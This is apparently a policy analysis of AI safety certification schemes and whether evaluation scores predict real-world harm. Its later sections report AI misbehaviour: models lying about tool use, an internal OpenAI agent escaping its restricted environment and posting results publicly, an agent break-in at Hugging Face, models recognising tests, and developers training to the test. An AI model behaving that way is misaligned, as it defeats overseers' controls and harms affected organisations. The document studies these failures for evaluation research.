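People check one sample from the largest bank by hand, and software checks another. The bank of questions the model should answer is a sensible addition, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot block sensitive topics entirely.

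The assessor also inspects documents and training data. For example, providers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images.

An average of 90% can hide complete failure on a particular risk. The largest bank needs only 20 questions for each of the seven risks to other people's rights, which include endangering someone's physical or mental health and invading their privacy. A service that failed all of those questions and passed everything else would score about

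$$1 - \frac{7 \times 20}{2000} = 93\%$$

The standard could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk, though the banks would need more than 20 questions per risk to make the results meaningful.

The standard contains rules for building question banks but no shared set of questions, so two providers may face quite different tests. It also suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then retest. This is a good way to fix a model, but the rules do not require those questions to differ from the ones in the official assessment. If the two banks overlap, a pass partly measures how well the model learned the test, though monthly updates to the banks should help.

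The standard gives no evidence for setting the pass mark at 90% rather than 80% or 99%. Providers must accept complaints, monitor their services and deal with the safety problems they find, so they should end up with records of what went wrong in use, but nobody has to compare those records with the test scores. The scores also don't measure how the services do on questions that somebody else wrote. Editors at CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

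### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, has no question banks or pass marks. National standards bodies approved it by vote. Under the general rules for ISO and IEC standards, a final draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The national bodies can approve a draft without results from companies that have tried it.

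An organisation that wants a certificate has to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and the effects on the people affected, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certifier looks for evidence of this in sources such as risk assessments, internal audit reports and staff interviews. Each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can hold the same certificate even if one tolerates far more risk than the other.

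The 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body then checks the certifier. In the United States, for example, ANAB accredited the audit firm Schellman to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman certifies the company's management system, but neither Schellman nor ANAB has to test the company's AI models.

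Certified management may well reduce harm, because a company that records its incidents and assigns someone to deal with them will probably fix problems faster than one that does neither. Researchers could test this by following certified and uncertified companies over time, but neither standard depends on the result.

An update to an AI system can make the result behind a certificate of test performance worthless, but a management certificate stays valid because it doesn't depend on how one version behaves. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice therefore needs a recent test result rather than a management certificate.

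### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail. Their experts draft a standard, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission assesses whether it meets the request. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard with some legal force.

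From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets whichever requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that the system doesn't meet them. Developers of some biometric systems can also assess their own system, instead of going to a notified body, if they apply harmonised standards in full. A weak harmonised standard could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of the systems it covers.

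The Commission compares the standard with the law and with its own request, which does not require data on harm. The Act's drafters evidently saw this gap, because Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a common format for reporting AI test results, also notes that the Act requires reproducible risk assessments, but current evaluation tools lack the basic standardisation to produce them.

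### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which take actions and don't just answer questions. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), developed it with partners including the nonprofit MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders is also involved. Schellman (2026), the standard's first authorised auditor, says in a press release that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and repeat tests every quarter. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence.

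This combination addresses two of the weaknesses above. The agent itself has to pass tests, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require, and the tests should catch any flaw introduced by an update within about three months. But the press release gives neither a pass mark nor the share of agents that fail, and outsiders need both to judge how much a pass means. AIUC also helps write the standard, run the tests and grant the certificates.

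AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, so it could be the best placed of the four to find out whether its test works. An insurer learns which customers make claims. If agents with better scores cost less in claims, that would be evidence that the test works, provided the company had not just insured safer customers to begin with. The press release contains no such figures, though the scheme was probably too young to have any.

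| Scheme | Who decides | What an applicant shows | Check against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Government agencies, after drafting with industry | Documents, data checks and test scores | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, by vote | A working management system | Not required |
| EU harmonised standards | European standards organisations and the Commission | Conformity with the standard | Not required, but authorities can act against compliant systems |
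| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with a consortium | Audit evidence and quarterly test results | None in the press release |

### How the OECD validates a chemical test

Chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, issues test guidelines that laboratories in its 38 member countries use to assess whether chemicals are safe. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) explains what must happen before a new method becomes a test guideline. Validation here, unlike in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, means showing that a method is reliable and relevant to a stated purpose. Although the guidance was written for biology-based tests, the OECD says its principles may apply to other methods.

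Suppose a laboratory invents a way to identify chemicals that irritate the eye without using live rabbits. The main steps are:

1. The developers write down the purpose of the test, the exact procedure, and the rule that turns a measurement into a verdict.
2. A small preliminary study, or prevalidation, finds out whether the procedure works well enough to justify a larger one.
3. The organisers choose a range of test chemicals and collect reference data on what each one does.
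4. They send the chemicals out under code, so that the laboratories don't know what they are testing.
5. Several laboratories follow the same procedure. Statisticians examine how far the results agree with one another and with the reference data.
6. Independent reviewers examine the whole study.

Some test methods do gain approval. NICEATM's *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*, a US government page on alternatives to animal testing, reports that the OECD added the OptiSafe method to its eye irritation guideline in 2024.

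The process is slow and depends on funding. In January 2023, the national officials who coordinate the OECD programme complained that there was too little funding to show that new methods work outside the laboratory that developed them. The OECD's guidance on validation, Guidance Document 34, took seven years to write, and its revision should be finished in 2027. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), the new version will have clearer criteria for when a method is ready to validate and more practical advice on training other laboratories to use it.

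AI developers may release several generations of models in seven years. The OECD's performance standards partly address this problem by allowing a modified method to be compared with one already validated. A regulator could do the same for China's question banks, which change every month. It could keep a fixed set of older models whose weaknesses it knows well, run each new bank on them, and investigate if the scores change.

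### Repeatability

A test should at least give similar results when it is repeated. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, 23 times on the same 95 tasks with the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

Some of the variation came from the agent, which took different steps each time. The rest came from the marking, because another AI model wrote and applied new criteria for each task on every run. The paper recommends fixed checks on observable results wherever possible, and AI judges only for questions of quality.

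LiveMCPBench measures capability and not safety, but the same amount of noise would be awkward in a certification test. Suppose the pass mark were 75% and scores followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation. A single run would pass about 15% of the time. A developer who could make five attempts and submit the best would pass more than half the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^5 \approx 0.56$$

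Averaging several runs reduces the error, but slowly. The standard error of the average is $5.4/\sqrt{n}$ points for $n$ runs, so reducing it to one point takes about 29 runs. An approved test therefore needs to specify how many runs to make, and developers should have to report every run.

Government institutes have found similar variation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on hacking tests in which two models attempted each task ten times. In a set of 79 tasks called Intercode, one model solved 45 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the reported results came from a single run for each combination of model and language.

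### When several institutes run the same test

The clearest evidence on whether different laboratories' results agree comes from late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores they recorded on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text.

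| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples for the maths problems and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2, which left 1.6 points between the highest and lowest scores.

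The gap on SQuAD2.0 was partly deliberate. The US institute wrote detailed instructions and refined them, while the others kept theirs basic, to see how much this mattered. It made a difference of more than nine points. The reported margins of error, 0.4 points for the UK and 0.3 for the US, were therefore almost no help in predicting what another institute would find. With a pass mark of 80%, the model would have passed the US institute's test but failed those run by the UK and Singapore.

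I find the maths result somewhat encouraging because it shows that institutes can get similar scores if they compare their methods. But the tests were easy and had clear right answers, and commercial evaluators may be less willing to show competitors their code. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original software, they might have agreed on a score about six points too low.

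The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran two more exercises. Its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, reported by Seah and colleagues, tested agents and is the most relevant to certification because it included fraud, data leaks and hacking.

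Singapore ran all the main fraud and leakage tests, and institutes elsewhere marked the results in their own languages. The results can therefore show how marking varied, but not whether another institute would have obtained the same behaviour from the agents. The two AI judges disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details, the humans failed it and some of the judges passed it.

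The humans had trouble too, sometimes disagreeing about whether the same behaviour was harmful. Some tasks were also ambiguous from the start. For example, it was unclear whether it is unsafe for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes concluded that evaluators should settle such cases before a test starts, which seems right for any test that decides who gets a certificate.

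The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. After a common baseline, each varied different settings, so the exercise was better suited to identifying which settings matter than to measuring how closely the three agreed. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and the randomness setting affected only one of the two models. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect, as both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode. If an approved list includes several tests for the same hazard and lets the developer choose between them, the developer could therefore be making the choice that most affects the result.

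Other laboratories can repeat a test only if they know how it was run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that 98% lacked at least one piece of information that the paper treats as the minimum for reproducing them. The common reporting format in *Every Eval Ever* should help, as should new guidance from the institutes' network. That guidance covers model settings, scoring criteria and record-keeping for third-party evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

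Full openness is risky, though, because developers can train on published questions, and some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous in themselves. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding such material. Following the OECD's example of coded samples, a trusted body could give the secret questions to several accredited evaluators, who would run them under the same conditions without showing them to developers.

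### Coverage of the hazard

Laboratories can all get the same results from a test that misses the danger. The OECD's procedure guards against this through the choice of test chemicals and reference data. For example, a test for eye irritants has to identify different kinds of irritant and clear chemicals that do no damage.

China's standard defines 31 risks, so readers can see what it omits. It has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for an AI agent that hacks a company on its own. Broad entries such as endangering national security might cover some of those cases, but a question bank could meet the minimum question counts without including any questions on either. A certificate should name the hazards that the test covered, because buyers will otherwise assume that "safe" covers the hazards that worry them most.

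A safety test on the right subject may still measure something else, such as competence. In the agent exercise by Seah and colleagues, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English because it could not carry them out. Under the exercise's rules, some of these counted as safety failures. The opposite mistake is more worrying. An agent may look safe because it cannot finish a harmful task, then become dangerous when the developer improves it.

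Realism was also a problem. The institutes used simulated tools to avoid hurting anyone, and adapted some tasks from tests designed for chatbots. In at least seven English-language cases, the agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for a benefits-number application while advising the user to treat such exercises responsibly. It is hard to know what it would have done if it had believed the application was real.

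AI testing mostly lacks reference data. A chemist can buy a known irritant to check a test, but there is no agreed collection of AI systems known to be safe or dangerous in use. The models with planted flaws that regulators could use to check evaluators would fill part of this gap, because they would also show whether an approved test separates flawed models from sound ones. Such evidence would be a much better basis for approval than a vote on the text.

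### Prediction, and what happens when a list gets ahead of it

The last thing to establish is predictive validity, which is hard even for chemicals. Researchers cannot put suspected irritants in people's eyes to validate a test, so the reference data often come from earlier animal experiments, which may not match what happens in humans. The use of human data was one of the two most controversial subjects at the 2002 conference that shaped the OECD guidance. For AI, the approval schemes do not collect the evidence needed to determine whether test scores predict harm in use.

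In medicine, regulators sometimes accept an indicator before the evidence for it is complete. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for how long patients live or how well they feel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) effectively keeps an approved list of tests by publishing a table of surrogate endpoints that it has accepted, or would accept, as a basis for approving drugs.

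The table includes endpoints for two kinds of approval. For traditional approval, the FDA wants strong evidence that a change in the endpoint predicts a benefit to patients. For accelerated approval, which is meant for serious conditions, the endpoint only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict one. The FDA therefore knowingly lists some endpoints before anyone has validated them. Dying patients may reasonably prefer a drug that probably works to waiting several more years.

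A good predictor can stop working when people start to treat it as a target. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on the placebo. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model to refuse every question in an approved bank without changing whatever made the model dangerous.

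The FDA's table at least distinguishes between the two kinds of approval, and companies that get the accelerated kind usually have to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Some have taken many years to do so, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to require that the trial be under way before approval. A body that lists AI tests could similarly list a promising test as provisional, name the incidents it is supposed to forecast, and set a date for removing it unless someone has compared the scores with what happened. Without a date, a provisional test would probably stay on the list for as long as developers kept passing it.

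## Do safety evaluation results predict what happens in use?

OpenAI forecast how often successive versions of ChatGPT would misbehave in use, then counted how often they did (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). None of the approval schemes requires this comparison. Neither this study nor the others that bear on the question followed up a certified evaluation. There were few to follow up, because as of February 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

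How well a result predicts what happens in use may depend on the kind of test. NPR distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: those that measure what a system can do, those that look for problematic behaviour, and those that assess a company's safety protocols. Predictions about behaviour are the easiest to check, because a developer can count bad replies in its logs within weeks. A capability test is meant to show what people could do with the model's help, and checking that takes an experiment with people. Safeguards have to hold against attackers, who change their methods when one stops working.

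### Forecasting ChatGPT's behaviour

The method follows work published in December 2025, which shares three authors with the study. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The company takes real conversations that users had with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A separate model then checks every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished work. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast. After the release, the same checker examines a sample of the new model's real conversations.

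The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and produced forecasts for three models. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 has an error of 2 if the real rate is either 5 or 20. The average error was 1.75. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others. Forecasts that put them in the usual order would correlate well even if they missed every change from one model to the next.

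Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test of the forecasts. OpenAI's usual evaluation for harmful content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. Challenging Prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. The sample is small, though, and several categories appear in it more than once. Both methods wrongly predicted less sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, when the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

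The table gives some of the figures for GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 replies. Challenging Prompts covers only harmful content, so it has no forecast for the last three rows.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
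| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

The row on non-violent wrongdoing gives reason to doubt certification based on a test score. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts on this subject, and GPT-5.4 gave none, but the rate in real use fell only from about 13 to 11. A certifier that required a perfect score would have rejected the older model and accepted the newer one, despite their similar rates in use. On extremism, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score, while the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 4.6.

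OpenAI chose these prompts because they were difficult, so they can uncover flaws worth fixing but are a poor guide to how often users will run into those flaws. As OpenAI points out, people usually test for misbehaviour they already have in mind, in contexts where it has occurred before. Models can also often recognise such tests.

#### A cheaper forecast

The simulation had a tougher rival in the assumption that nothing will change. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 did about as well overall. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was no better under the scoring rule that OpenAI had registered in advance. For each category, the rule gives a forecast a penalty of

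$$-\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of bad replies among the $N$ that OpenAI checked. A forecast does badly if it makes the actual count look unlikely. Big misses on common kinds of misbehaviour cost the most, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, where the old rate was a much better guide.

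The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A certifier would care most about categories that change this much, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

OpenAI registered one set of forecasts in March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. These did not significantly outperform either the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts did beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006, or 0.047 after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse). The researchers disclose all of this and do not call the result confirmatory. A certifier who had to decide before the release would have had only the March forecasts.

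#### The largest error

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers ran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own real conversations. The rates still didn't match those in use, so the main problem was an unrealistic test environment, not a change in what users asked for. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

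The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that an automated search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. The same kind of search found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. That sample was large enough to catch any new misbehaviour that occurred at least three times per 100,000. This assumes that the search never misses a type with ten or more examples, which a single success only weakly supports.

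### What the forecasts leave out

The forecast and the later count both depend on the same automated checker. If it misses a subtle kind of deception, both figures will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can predict roughly what its checker will find, but nobody counted how many users were harmed.

The sample also left out business customers, people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, and conversations with attachments. Anyone planning a crime has a good reason to fall into one of these categories.

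Rare failures are a bigger problem. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a simulation of a million:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

If users then had a billion conversations with the model, about 100 would go wrong in this way. The FRONTIER Act and California's November proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, where this kind of forecast is weakest. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, but they have not yet tried it. This method would not help with dangers from abilities that no earlier model had.

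The rate of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI kept adjusting the instructions it gave the model. A rate on a certificate could therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the developer released no new version.

Independent evaluators would find it harder to make such forecasts because user conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot get this kind of evidence. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. Even an excellent evaluator limited to public data would therefore predict less accurately than the developer. An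 IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act could ask for the developer's records, which might include real conversations if privacy rules allowed.

All these figures were produced by one company's staff from its own chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies from elsewhere. In one, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so anyone relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change. In the other, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Any sample that large will contain some bad answers, so this result would be more useful if it showed whether models with better scores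 gave fewer of them.

### Agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Evaluators can fairly easily cut off a chat and generate a new reply. This is harder with an agent, which may have made hundreds of tool calls using files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the real files and services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier calls. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a detector that had to pick the real session from a pair. The detector wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had neither the code nor the records, and 49.5% of the time when it had both. Guessing would give 50%. The simulation is clearly realistic, but its forecasts could still be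 wrong, and the study gives no later count to check its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited use by staff in ways the pre-release evaluations had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. Once, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel, but the task instructions said to publish them. A test designed for models that give up quickly could easily miss this kind of persistence.

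OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on these led to safer behaviour in use, as advocates of certification would hope. However, it gives no figures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a system to monitor it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new evaluations contributed.

The break-in at Hugging Face became public in the same month. It began during a capability test of agents' hacking skills. A high score on such a test would show that the agents could break into a company's systems, but not whether they would leave their assigned targets to do so, which is a question of behaviour.

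The incident counts as a failed prediction only if an earlier result had indicated that such behaviour was unlikely. OpenAI's post does not provide that result, because it concerns a different model. But it does show that the company's evaluations had failed to detect the same general problem, a model getting around the limits of its environment, in at least one other system. OpenAI's observations of older models were reassuring but did not reliably indicate how later models would behave.

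Such events are harder to foresee when there are more agents. If a developer runs one agent 100 times and it never breaks out, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a test with 1,000 agents would produce about 30 break-outs, or more if the agents could learn from one another. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents adds sources of variation to the results.

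Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with that view, because an agent could break into a company merely to do better on its immediate task. But the incident suggests that evidence about long-term goals is not enough to certify an agent as safe to run.

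### From written biology tests to the laboratory

The best models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has led to fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their usual safety classifiers were off.

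The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials themselves. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so chatbots could have reduced the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

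Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, but the chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked and took about six days less to grow cells successfully.

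Specialists and experienced forecasters also made predictions, which were wrong by a wide margin. They expected 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, overestimating both groups' completion rates and the advantage of having a chatbot.

Hong and colleagues offer some explanations for the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might notice these errors and ask a better question, but a novice may not know enough to. Some of the work also depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The same test score could therefore mean little extra danger from novices but much more from trained biologists.

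The trial does not prove that chatbots are safe. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The participants used the models available between June and August 2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and one other funder each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

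The trial compared people who had chatbots with people who did not, rather than models with high and low test scores, so it cannot show whether the written tests rank models correctly by how dangerous they are. Researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores to find that out. In the meantime, a low score may be better evidence than a high one if the model was not underperforming on purpose, because a model cannot give users information it lacks. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but a certifier should not treat it as an estimate of how many more people could make a virus.

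### Safeguards

The evidence is thinnest on safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attacks on them still succeed relatively often, though less than before, and that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI.

The choice of questions can hide important differences between chatbots. In research cited by the Report, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably refused the most dangerous questions related to suicide and answered the most harmless ones, but they diverged on questions in between, such as how to buy a gun in the United States. An approved test with only clear-cut questions would give all three full marks and miss the cases where a user's safety might depend on the choice of chatbot.

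OpenAI tested the new monitor for its long-running model by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the cases it missed to be minor. In the several weeks after it restored access, it saw no serious attempt by the model to get around the safeguards, so later experience agrees with the test so far. But this was a short period of limited use inside the company, the test included only failures the designers already knew about, and OpenAI could count only the attempts it noticed.

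Human attackers would be a tougher test. A filter that stops 99% of attacks before release could stop far fewer a month later, once someone has published a way around it. The original result could still have been accurate for the attacks known at the time. A certificate for a safeguard would therefore need to expire soon or require frequent retesting.

### Do tests measure what their names suggest?

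Scores can also fail to predict behaviour because of low construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, selected from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the reviewed articles compared their results with a more realistic setting.

Many benchmarks also reused material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can cope with larger numbers. The review has its own measurement problem, since pairs of reviewers who examined the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

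An older worry is that safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and compared this with its results on safety tests. MT-Bench, which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of about 0.68 among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and advertise it as a safer one, which the researchers called "safetywashing". A test that correlates with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may well cause fewer accidents. But a rising score would hide the greater damage a criminal could do with them.

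In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two tests that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, but safety tests with the same label often produced rankings that agreed only weakly. In some cases, tests that shared a format agreed better than tests that shared a subject. So while some safety tests may track capability, as Ren and colleagues found, others do not correlate well with each other.

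Two good tests can agree only weakly if they measure different kinds of bias. In that case, a certificate with only the words "tested for bias" is too vague. Desai and colleagues compared tests only with other tests, so their results cannot show which ones predict discrimination in use.

BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social stereotypes, seems to be mislabeled as a bias test. Its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. If an approved list included BBQ as a test of bias, a developer could improve its result by making the model better at reasoning, even if the model treated no one more fairly.

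## Can a system be certified without being safer?

A developer that trained its model to do well on a flawed test such as BBQ could earn a certificate without breaking any rule. A certificate also fails to reflect a system's hazards when the developer reports only its best result, when the model recognises a test and behaves differently, or when the system changes after passing. Tests go out of date too, sometimes within months.

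### Improving only what the test measures

Suppose a system's score $S$ is the sum of two parts:

$$S = G + T$$

$G$ is general safety, which protects people in ordinary use as well as in the test. $T$ is improvement that shows up only on the test. Three developers want a certificate with a pass mark of 80. A week of general safety work adds one point to $G$. A week of practice on the test adds four points to $T$, but only if the developer knows what is in the test.

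| Developer | General safety | Score on an unseen test | Score once the test is public and a pass is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Only A passes the unseen test. Once the test is published, B can close its gap with 2.5 weeks of practice instead of 10 weeks of real work, and C can do it in 5 weeks instead of 20. All three now pass, and the average general safety of certified systems falls from 85 to about 72. No system has become more dangerous, but a buyer can no longer use certification to tell A from C.

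With many developers, the damage shows up in the correlation between score and general safety. If $G$ and $T$ vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_T$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_T^2}}$$

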